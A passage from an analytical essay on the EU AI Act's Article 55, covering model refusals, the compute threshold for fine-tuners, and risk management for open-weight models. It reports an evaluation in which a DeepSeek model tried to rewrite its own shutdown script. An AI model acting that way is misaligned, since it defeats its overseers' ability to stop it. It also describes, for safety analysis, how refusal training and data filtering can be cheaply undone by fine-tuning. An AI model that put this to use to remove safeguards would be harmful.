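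That comparison can at best show an effect of the Code, not of Article 55, which also applies to non-signatories. Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company's model will refuse even plainly harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 biology requests that any careful model should refuse and put each to every model five times. Mistral Large 3, whose maker has signed the Code, refused only once in 75 attempts.

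Comparing the answers given to users inside and outside the EU would be more informative, but none of the political studies does this. *RefusalBench* compares companies by home region instead, although an American company can give European users different answers. The paper found no clear difference between American and Asian companies, and it included only one European model.

### Other explanations

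Company policy explains much of how often models refuse. In 2025 xAI was the only one of the eight companies without specific rules against hate speech or disinformation, and its model refused nothing. Other companies deliberately reduced refusals. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite Meta's statement that Llama 4 refuses less than 2% of requests on debated political and social subjects, down from 7% for an earlier version. In *RefusalBench*, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, after allowing for the task and the level of risk, though this estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78.

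The models were more willing to set out an argument than to write a post. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 answered every request for arguments but refused 42% of requests for Facebook posts. A company's concern for its reputation would explain this, because journalists may ask which chatbot wrote a nasty post if it spreads. The duty to prevent harmful manipulation could also explain it, because posts are more useful than summaries of arguments to someone running an influence campaign. But the gap was even wider in January 2024, when Claude refused every request for a post.

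American politics may have reduced refusals. In 2023, critics said ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. In July 2025, shortly before the second Future of Free Speech test, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. The order gave companies that wanted government contracts a reason to make their chatbots more even-handed just before the EU's duty began.

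Chinese law is the most likely explanation for some of the other results. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were the only ones to refuse requests for arguments in 2025, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and Taiwan. This shows that a model can closely reflect a government's restrictions, but Article 55 doesn't give companies a list of subjects to restrict.

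Researchers disagree about how much training data explains the differences between models. Greene and Shapiro think it unlikely that the data differ much between large commercial models, so they attribute most of the variation to companies' design choices. The Oversight Board suspects that both matter, with the data creating weak associations and later training producing the more consistent behaviour. The Board's view seems more plausible for criticism of governments, because a model trained on many articles about people jailed for insulting the Thai king could learn to treat the subject as dangerous without any instruction from its developer. A model's explanation of its own answer doesn't help decide between these causes, because such explanations are often unrelated to how the model produced the answer.

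The available evidence therefore gives no sign that the Act has increased refusals of political opinion. An effect on refusals of biology questions is more plausible, because a provider that expects to justify its safety margin to the AI Office may choose a wider one. But Anthropic has its own reasons to fear misuse, and Okonkwo and colleagues say they measured behaviour and not its cause.

### How to isolate the Act's effect

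A better study would estimate what the same models would have refused without the Act. Researchers would need several thousand lawful prompts in multiple European languages, chosen by a fixed rule so that nobody could hand-pick the most awkward subjects. Some prompts would ask for political opinions, some for technical information related to weapons or cyberattacks, and some for material that makes companies nervous but has little to do with systemic risk, such as graphic crime fiction.

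Each month, the researchers would send every prompt several times from accounts inside and outside the EU. They would test models that fall under Article 55 alongside similar models that do not, and record the exact version each time. They would use the companies' own apps as well as their programming interfaces, to include any filters the apps add.

They could then compare the changes in the two groups. Suppose refusals of political prompts rose from 10% to 14% in the models under Article 55, and from 10% to 12% in the others. The extra two-percentage-point rise in the first group might be due to the Act. If refusals of crime fiction rose by just as much, a general change in company policy would be a better explanation.

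A company might also apply its European rules to all its models and users, because one set of filters is cheaper to run than two. Both groups would then change together, so the comparison would miss the effect. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by tracking refusals after a particular event, such as a letter from a commissioner during the 2027 French presidential campaign. A sudden rise in refusals about French candidates, soon after the letter and only at the company that received it, would be strong evidence of official pressure.

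The most direct evidence would be in the companies' internal records. If an engineer widened a filter on election questions because the legal department was worried about Article 55, an email or a note attached to the change may well record that reason. The AI Office has no obvious reason to look for cases in which its own powers made a company too cautious. Outside researchers would need the company's permission, a court case or a whistleblower to see the records.

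## When does someone who fine-tunes a model take on the duty?

Researchers usually test a model as its provider released it, but anyone who fine-tunes the model can make it refuse more or fewer requests. If everyone who did this became responsible for systemic risk under Article 55, many would have a reason to leave the original refusals in place. Under the Commission's guidelines, almost none of them take on the duty, because it applies only to those who change the model significantly. That usually means using more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

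Recital 97 of the AI Act mentions that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when this happens or who then becomes the provider. The interpretation that matters in practice is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025.

The Commission does not appear to have revised this part of the guidelines since publishing them. Its FAQ still gave the same thresholds in April 2026, and *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, reports no change for modifiers. The update dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but the year looks like a mistake for 2025, when the Commission opened its consultation in April and published the guidelines on 18 July.

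### The one-third threshold

A downstream modifier is someone who changes another provider's model and isn't acting on that provider's behalf. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality ...". It took the idea from EU product rules, under which a product may count as new if someone has overhauled it to change its performance, purpose or type.

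The Commission uses training compute as an indication of significant change. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Modifiers don't always know that figure, because many companies keep it secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

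- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of the 10^25 FLOP in the Act's presumption
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, which is a third of the guideline figure of 10^23 FLOP.

These fallbacks are usually stricter than the main rule, since most models in each group used more compute than the group's minimum. A provider that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make things harder for people who build on its model, so those people have good reason to try to estimate that compute.

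### A worked example

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 novels. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the company needs

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

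The threshold is a third of the original compute:

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The fine-tune is about 5,000 times too small. To reach the threshold, the company would need about

(1.27 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 5.2 × 10^12 tokens,

or 5.2 trillion. Even under the stricter fallback, it would need about 1.4 trillion.

Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, three times as many as the company would need. This ratio follows from the formula because the number of parameters is the same for the original training and the modification, and so cancels out. For ordinary fine-tuning, the test is therefore roughly whether the modifier trains the model on more than a third as much text as the original provider did.

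The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Its consultation draft of April 2025 had a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, above which a modifier would have become the provider of a general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A modifier would reach that threshold with about 1.2 billion tokens on the 405-billion-parameter model, an amount a large company might well use, but would need 500 billion tokens on a model of one billion parameters. The draft would therefore have put the heaviest burden on people who fine-tune large models, even if they used modest amounts of data.

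The calculation is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating those answers also takes compute, so a modifier using this method may approach the threshold with fewer tokens, depending on how much of that compute the Commission counts.

It is also unclear whether the compute used in repeated modifications is counted together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article, points out that the guidelines don't address this. A company that used a fifth of the original compute in March and another fifth in September would be below the threshold each time but above it in total. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total, which seems wise, since the Commission would be unlikely to accept a rule that companies could avoid by spacing out their modifications.

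The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It expects the number to grow as people spend more compute on modifying models, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

### A provider's own updates

The one-third threshold applies only to those who modify a model they didn't originally develop. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 on another 6 trillion tokens, the Commission would still consider the result the same model.

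The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model or has someone else do to it, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. This includes fine-tuning the model, merging it with other models and making a smaller version.

The European Commission explains in its FAQ that providers often make small changes to a model after release, and sometimes larger ones that they market under a new name. It found no good way to decide which changes should create a new model, so for legal certainty it treats every version from one pre-training run as the same model. The 2025 draft also included a compute threshold for the original provider, but the Commission dropped it.

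This makes sense because the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. The duty therefore still covers a retrained version that counts as the same model. An outsider who fine-tunes the model has no such duty at first, so the Commission needs to set a point at which it begins.

The broad definition creates a gap during the transition, because the Commission accepts that the extra time for models released before August 2025 may also cover versions released now from the same pre-training run. Outsiders may not be able to tell which versions share a run, because technical details of training are often secret. So anyone comparing refusals before and after the duty began can't rely on release dates to know whether the duty applied to a model.

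### What the modifier then has to do

Published summaries seem to differ on what a modifier who crosses the threshold must do. In its General FAQ, the European Commission says it limits the obligations for significant modifications to "documenting the modification itself". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, also describes the duties as limited to the modification. But in its article on downstream modification, the same firm concludes that someone who creates a new model from one with systemic risk must comply with Article 55.

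When someone modifies a model, paragraph 68 of the guidelines limits the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The modifier has to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added.

Paragraphs 70 and 71, which cover models with systemic risk, contain no such limit. If someone modifies a model classified as having systemic risk and becomes the provider of the modified version, the Commission presumes that this version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all four duties in Article 55. The FAQ describes the paperwork correctly but omits the Article 55 duties.

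A modifier could still argue for the narrower version. Recital 109 of the Act states that a modifier's obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", and doesn't exclude models with systemic risk. However, its example is technical documentation, which is much easier to divide between two companies than risk is. Suppose a model already has a lot of microbiology knowledge and a lab trains it to operate laboratory robots. The danger may come from the combination, so testing only the new skill would miss it.

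The Commission's reason for applying Article 55 here is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so someone else has to assess it.

A company that modifies a model can contest the systemic-risk label, like any other provider. If it retrained a model from 2024, for example, it might be able to show that the result is well behind the best models of 2026. Arguing that it had added a good filter would not help, because the Commission treats filters as mitigation of a risk that still exists, not as evidence that there is no risk.

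Below the threshold, the modifier has none of these duties, but the guidelines don't say who is responsible for its changes. Orrick infers that the original provider is responsible. That would be awkward, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they changed. Orrick also suggests an exception if the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. That exception is doubtful, because under the guidelines a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, and a new name doesn't change how a model works.

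### Is compute the right measure?

A modifier can easily calculate compute before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data, without running any tests.

But the Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it is an even worse proxy for which requests a model will refuse. A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. Refusal training comes later and mostly teaches the model when not to use that knowledge. Someone can undo it without teaching the model any biology or chemistry, so about a thousand example conversations can be enough. Merging the weights of two models can also change behaviour a good deal with almost no training compute.

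The threshold can also wrongly cover minor changes. A lab could train a model on 6 trillion tokens of text much like the original data and change it only slightly.

The one-third threshold also gives odd results for very large models. A third of the compute for Llama 3.1 is more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for an entirely new model. If a model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could use 16 times that threshold and still be below a third. It would be strange to treat so much training as insignificant just because the original provider used even more.

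Officially, the test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indication of that. The Commission could therefore decide that a small fine-tune had made someone a provider because it greatly increased a systemic risk, but it has given little sign of wanting to. The General FAQ says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and then equates these with crossing the one-third threshold. The Commission's guidelines expressly allow exceptions, in both directions, to the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, but the part on modifiers has no similar passage.

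### Testing the model's behaviour instead

An alternative is to test whether the modified model behaves differently. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines ways to do this.

They first considered the Act's existing test for high-risk AI systems, which defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies with the Act's requirements, or that alters its intended purpose. The test doesn't transfer well to general-purpose models because they have no single intended purpose. It isn't settled even for AI systems, since the Commission was still preparing guidelines on it in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

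Pacchiardi and colleagues then propose two direct measurements. The first compares the models' abilities: evaluators score each model in four broad areas and add up the differences. If the original scores 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the modified version scores 5, 4, 6 and 3, the distance between them is 2. With this method, successive changes in the same direction add up, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by making its modification in stages.

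The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. A regulator could treat the modified version as new if the score fell below some limit.

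Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare models' abilities, because a model is general-purpose if it can do many different tasks. But they acknowledge that a model's "propensities (and hence risk)" can change while its abilities stay the same. Removing refusals is one such change, and a test of abilities could easily miss it. Comparing individual answers could detect it if the questions covered dangerous subjects. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the comparison but leave the details for later work.

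They also discuss indicators that are easier to measure, including compute and the amount of data. The idea is to test many modified models, find out how well each indicator predicts changes in behaviour, and set thresholds accordingly. They don't recommend specific thresholds because they consider that a policy choice. The Commission bases its one-third threshold on an expectation that so much training will produce a significant change, not on an experiment of this kind.

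Testing behaviour would be more accurate, but a modifier would learn whether it was a provider only after training the model and testing both versions. A small company might not be able to afford that. The result would also depend on which questions the evaluators chose, and a company could train its model to do well on them.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses an alternative in which regulators require the original developer to restrict what others can do to its model. For example, the developer might have to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, or revoke access from customers who weaken the safeguards. This would spare modifiers from legal duties of their own, but some could no longer make the changes they wanted. The approach is also feasible only while the developer controls access to the model.

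The compute threshold is crude, but it has an advantage for free speech over a behavioural test. If any marked change in refusals made someone a provider, a person who fine-tuned a model to write harsher political satire might have to prove that this hadn't increased a systemic risk. Under the present rule, that person can ignore Article 55, but someone who removes refusals about biological weapons usually can too.

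### Three modifiers

The table shows three ways of modifying the 405-billion-parameter model. The amounts of data are invented but realistic.

| Modification | Training data | Compute | Compared with the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's customer-service fine-tune | 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | About 100,000 times too small |
| A hobbyist's less restrictive variant | 2,000 examples of 500 tokens | 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP | About 5 million times too small |
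| A large lab's continued training | 6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | About 15% above it |

The bank becomes the provider of the AI system it builds, not of the model. If it trains the chatbot to discuss only banking, the chatbot will refuse every question about an election. The refusals block lawful speech the model could have produced, but they have nothing to do with Article 55.

Banks and other companies can also change a chatbot's behaviour without modifying the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify better prompts and access to tools as changes to the system around the model. In complicated products, the model is harder to distinguish from the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes this to gaps in the current definitions, which make it unclear who has a provider's obligations.

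If the bank fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, the bank may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. When the weights stay on the provider's servers, there is a good argument that the provider made the change, which would make the fine-tuned model part of the original model's lifecycle.

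The bank may still have duties under its contract. Orrick recommends that providers require their customers to report any fine-tuning, allow audits and pay for fines that result from their changes. A cautious provider could use the same contract to prohibit customers from weakening the model's refusals, including on subjects that pose no systemic risk.

The hobbyist is even further below the threshold than the bank, although the model's behaviour may change much more. If the variant only argues for unpopular opinions, it adds no significant systemic risk, and the hobbyist should fall outside the duty on any reading of the guidelines.

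If the variant also helps with biological weapons, the Commission could argue that the systemic risk has changed significantly, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used. If that argument succeeded, Article 55 would require evaluations and security measures that hardly any individual could carry out, so in practice the person would have to withdraw the variant.

The Commission would first have to show that the hobbyist had placed the model on the market. The Act defines this as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. A company that publishes a free model to attract customers probably meets the definition, but someone who uploads a variant as a private experiment may not.

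The lab clearly crosses the threshold, and is unlikely to do so by accident. At a realistic speed of 400 trillion operations per second, the training would take a single high-end chip about 10 million hours, so the lab would need thousands of chips for months. It has to estimate the compute in advance, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply for that model. The lab would be a new provider placing a new model on the market, so it would presumably have to comply at once. It could avoid this by stopping at 5 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, though the Commission might still decide that the change was significant. If Meta had hired the lab to do the work, the modified model would be Meta's and the one-third test would not apply.

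A lab can also turn a model without systemic risk into one with it. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the lab adds 3 × 10^24, the lab has used more than a third of the original compute, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

Once the lab is a provider, it has the same duties under Article 55 as any other company, so it could remove refusals about political opinion much more easily than refusals about biological weapons.

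## What must the maker of an open-weight model do about changes made by others?

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model rarely becomes its provider, so the company that published the weights is mostly responsible for planning for such changes. That company can't monitor how people use an open-weight model or recall it, but Article 55 still applies if the model has systemic risk.

The European Commission makes those who modify a model responsible only for changes so large that the original provider can't foresee their effect on the risk. A small fine-tune that removes refusals is easy to foresee, which suggests that the original provider has to take it into account.

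### Why the open-source exemptions stop at systemic risk

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. The Commission's reasons are that open models contribute to research and innovation and that a published model is already fairly transparent. Providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

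The Act's open-source exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, and Article 55 has none of its own. Publishing the weights lets outsiders inspect a model, but it also lets anyone run it without the provider's safeguards. Transparency is therefore a good reason to excuse a provider from describing its model, but not from checking whether the model is dangerous.

Many downloadable models wouldn't qualify for the open-source exemptions, because the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The Commission says a licence fails this test if it requires companies with a large number of users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. The licence doesn't affect the duties in Article 55, which are the same for open-source, merely downloadable and hosted models.

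### What still works after a download

Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get the output filter, which runs on the provider's servers, and can weaken the model's refusals by training it further. The Code by Samwald and colleagues still requires mitigations to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The provider must take its release strategy into account, so a safeguard that is good enough for a hosted chatbot may not be enough when the same model can be downloaded.

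The provider has to test the effects of such changes before release. Its evaluators must try to defeat the safeguards, including by fine-tuning, and must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. OpenAI ran such a test before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this copy stayed below its threshold for high risk.

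If such a test shows that the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed every refusal, the provider does not need refusals to satisfy Article 55. It can then publish a model that answers almost anything, which is also good for free speech.

If the result is bad, the provider has to look for a measure that still works after the model is downloaded. A licence can prohibit dangerous uses, and the Commission accepts such terms in an open-source licence if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. These terms may influence a company concerned about its reputation and legal risk, but someone planning an attack will ignore them. The provider can also verify people before they download the model, but an open-source licence must let them redistribute it, so the checks may achieve little after the first few downloads.

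The provider can offer tools, such as a separate filter for companies that build on the model. A bank would probably install the filter, but an attacker would leave it out.

Staged release is more useful. The Code's example is "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The provider runs the model on its own servers for a few months, learns how people misuse it, and then publishes the weights if the risk is acceptable. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws the model can find. The delay doesn't make the weights any safer, though, so it helps less with biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines take much longer to prepare.

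### How long training-data filtering lasts

The other option is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge during pre-training, since that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of terms linked to risky biology. Their stricter filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, 8% to 9% of the documents in the main stage of training. The resulting models knew much less about risky biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

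The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of it, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models, or about 1/600 of the Commission's one-third threshold. Someone who undid the filter would therefore not normally become a provider. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing time would cost less than $100.

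Their estimate assumes that the person already has suitable training text, and they note that some people would lack the skill to do it. Skill matters because, under the Code, providers should consider the abilities of likely attackers. But if one skilled person restores the knowledge and publishes the result, unskilled people can download it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning.

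Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, about $80 of computing time restored the lost performance. Such models are too narrow to fall under Article 55, but they are a useful test of filtering training data.

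Restoring it took more effort in larger protein models, which is encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is less encouraging about language models, because larger ones needed less further training relative to the compute originally spent on them. But filtering was still much harder to undo than "unlearning", an attempt to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing a filter that removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning.

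A newer method actively trains a model against a subject during pre-training, instead of only leaving out text about it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed after filtering alone. The result is promising, but the model had only 1 billion parameters, and many models under Article 55 are hundreds of times larger.

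### What filtering costs honest users

General tests can easily miss useful knowledge or abilities that a model loses through filtering. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and a model can do well on history and mathematics while missing facts that an epidemiologist needs. In the protein experiments, filtering reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations mostly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost not at all for some other viral families. A filter can therefore deprive HIV researchers of a useful tool and still leave much of the ability it was meant to remove.

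A company can switch off an output filter for a virologist it has vetted, but it can't give them access to knowledge the model never learned. Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that might help, in which the developer concentrates the risky knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer then removes that part from the public version and keeps the complete version for trusted users. An honest researcher could also retrain the public version, since undoing a filter costs a virologist as little as it costs an attacker.

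None of these filters targets political opinion. Removing papers on pathogens doesn't stop a model from criticising a government's pandemic policy, although a very broad filter might leave it with fewer facts to use.

### Comparing a new model with an existing one

The Code lets a provider do less work if a new model is about as safe as an existing one. The provider picks a "safe reference model", which can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or one that has passed the full assessment. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

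A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about
- the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk
- no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, is likely to make the risk materially greater.

The provider can then skip the independent outside evaluation for that risk. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

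Publishing weights makes these conditions harder to meet. If the reference model is available only through the provider's own chatbot, a downloadable model with the same test scores creates a new danger, because someone could remove its safeguards. The provider would probably need an open-weight model for comparison. It could use another company's model only if it had all the information needed for a full assessment, which the weights alone may not provide.

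Existing open models also affect how much danger a new one adds. If people can already download a model that helps with weapons, a second one that gives the same help lowers the barriers for attackers very little. The Code's security rules similarly don't require a signatory to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already available for download.

This argument favours publication, but providers could take it too far. If each of ten successive models raised a risk by 7% over the one before, no single increase would look important, yet the last model would be almost twice as risky as the starting point. The Code limits this by requiring the reference model itself to have acceptable risks, so a company can't justify publishing a dangerous model just because a competitor has already published one.

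### Where open-weight developers stand

Among companies that publish weights, Mistral AI, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta and the Chinese developers have not.

Some well-known open models may fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

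6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a third of the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, and DeepSeek's later models may be over the line.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its own policy on systemic risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will assess downloadable models separately from its website and programming interface, and will test them without the safeguards on its servers. An evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI shortly beforehand supports this approach. In its tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's safeguards and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

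DeepSeek will sort its models into three tiers, separately for each area of risk:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish them after its standard safety checks.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need further analysis, mitigation and the approval of an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its assessment shows a sufficient margin below its "red lines", and the committee must approve.

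Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists four areas that match the Code's four specified risks, except that they omit radiological and nuclear harm. DeepSeek could therefore offer the policy to the Commission as part of its "alternative adequate means" of compliance, though there is no report that it has done so.

The Commission might find DeepSeek's risk management policy too weak. Its L1 tier compares a new model with the strongest open one, whether or not that open model is safe. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full safety analyses for the top tier. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the journalist 刘 (2026) also doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

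Chinese developers have to consider their own government too. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* argues that open weights serve Beijing's security interests, because officials and soldiers can run the models offline without depending on a foreign supplier.

European companies have a similar reason to want them. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes how the US export controls of June 2026 pushed European firms towards Chinese open models. Siemens, for example, has expanded its use of Alibaba's Qwen. If EU rules kept such models out, these firms would depend more on American companies that can cut off their access.

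A foreign developer can also try to avoid the duty by clearly excluding the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. A German software firm could therefore have Article 55 duties for a model it didn't train, and would probably choose a different model.

Supporters of open models have long asked for rules that small developers can follow. In July 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, a group including Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and the non-profit research group EleutherAI called for requirements proportionate to the risk. EleutherAI later worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on *Deep Ignorance*, so an organisation can support open weights and still worry about their misuse.

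Other civil society groups have pushed in the opposite direction. ARTICLE 19 and its allies wanted the Code to include more compulsory risks, each of which would have given providers another possible reason to withhold weights.

### Could the duty stop publication altogether?

Suppose tests show that a new model gives substantial help with biological weapons once someone removes its refusals, and that filtering its training data doesn't solve the problem. A signatory may not publish the weights until it finds a fix that works. It could still offer the model through its own chatbot, with a filter.

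Withholding the weights restricts speech more seriously than filtering certain answers, because it also prevents every harmless use that depends on having the weights. A satirist can't fine-tune the model to be ruder, and a newspaper can't use it to search leaked documents on its own computers. Everyone has to accept the company's refusals and its monitoring, and the company can tighten both whenever it likes.

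The reply is that the decision depends on dangerous capability, not viewpoint. A provider could publish a model that argued for abolishing the EU in every answer, as long as it had no dangerous abilities, but would have to keep a neutral model on its own servers if that model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The restriction would end if the provider found a lasting safeguard or if better defences made the risk acceptable.

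This reply is convincing for biological weapons, because the harm could be enormous and hosted access preserves much of the model's value for lawful speech. The loss is still not trivial, but "censorship" is a misleading name for a rule that would apply in the same way to a model with any political leaning or none.

The reply is much weaker for harmful manipulation, because the dangerous ability is largely the ability to write persuasively for a particular reader, which a model also needs to draft a campaign speech. Filtering the training data does little to prevent persuasion, and once the weights are public, the provider has no accounts to monitor. If the AI Office found this risk unacceptable in an open model, the provider's only option might be to withhold the model.

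The AI Office would currently find it hard to make its case. People can already download models that write persuasive messages, so the Office would have to show that the new model made manipulation significantly easier. Social media platforms can also remove the fake accounts that a campaign needs. But the Code doesn't say how much persuasive ability is too much, and a nervous provider might withhold its weights before this is clarified. The Commission could make this less likely by stating in its guidelines that skill at ordinary political argument is not a reason to withhold a model.

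DeepSeek's policy shows that a developer outside the Code may decide to hold back its most capable models, so withholding weights would not by itself be evidence of EU pressure.

### Less restrictive variants already in circulation

Withholding a new model doesn't affect copies of older ones. The *International AI Safety Report*, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, notes that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model after its weights become public. The Code mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but in practice a provider can only take down its own download page and ask other websites to do the same, and people who have the files can keep running them.

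A provider covered by Article 55 still has to monitor what others do with its model. The Code suggests checking software repositories, public forums and social media. If a modified version shows that the safeguards are easier to remove than the provider thought, the provider may have to update its report to the AI Office and reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. A version that only writes harsher satire adds no systemic risk, so the provider has nothing to correct.

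The Commission says that providers of models released before August 2025 don't have to retrain them where it is impossible to do so for past actions. Even if a provider published a safer version, users could keep the old one. The variants hobbyists have already made from these models will therefore remain available to people who want fewer refusals on politics and to people who want help with something dangerous.
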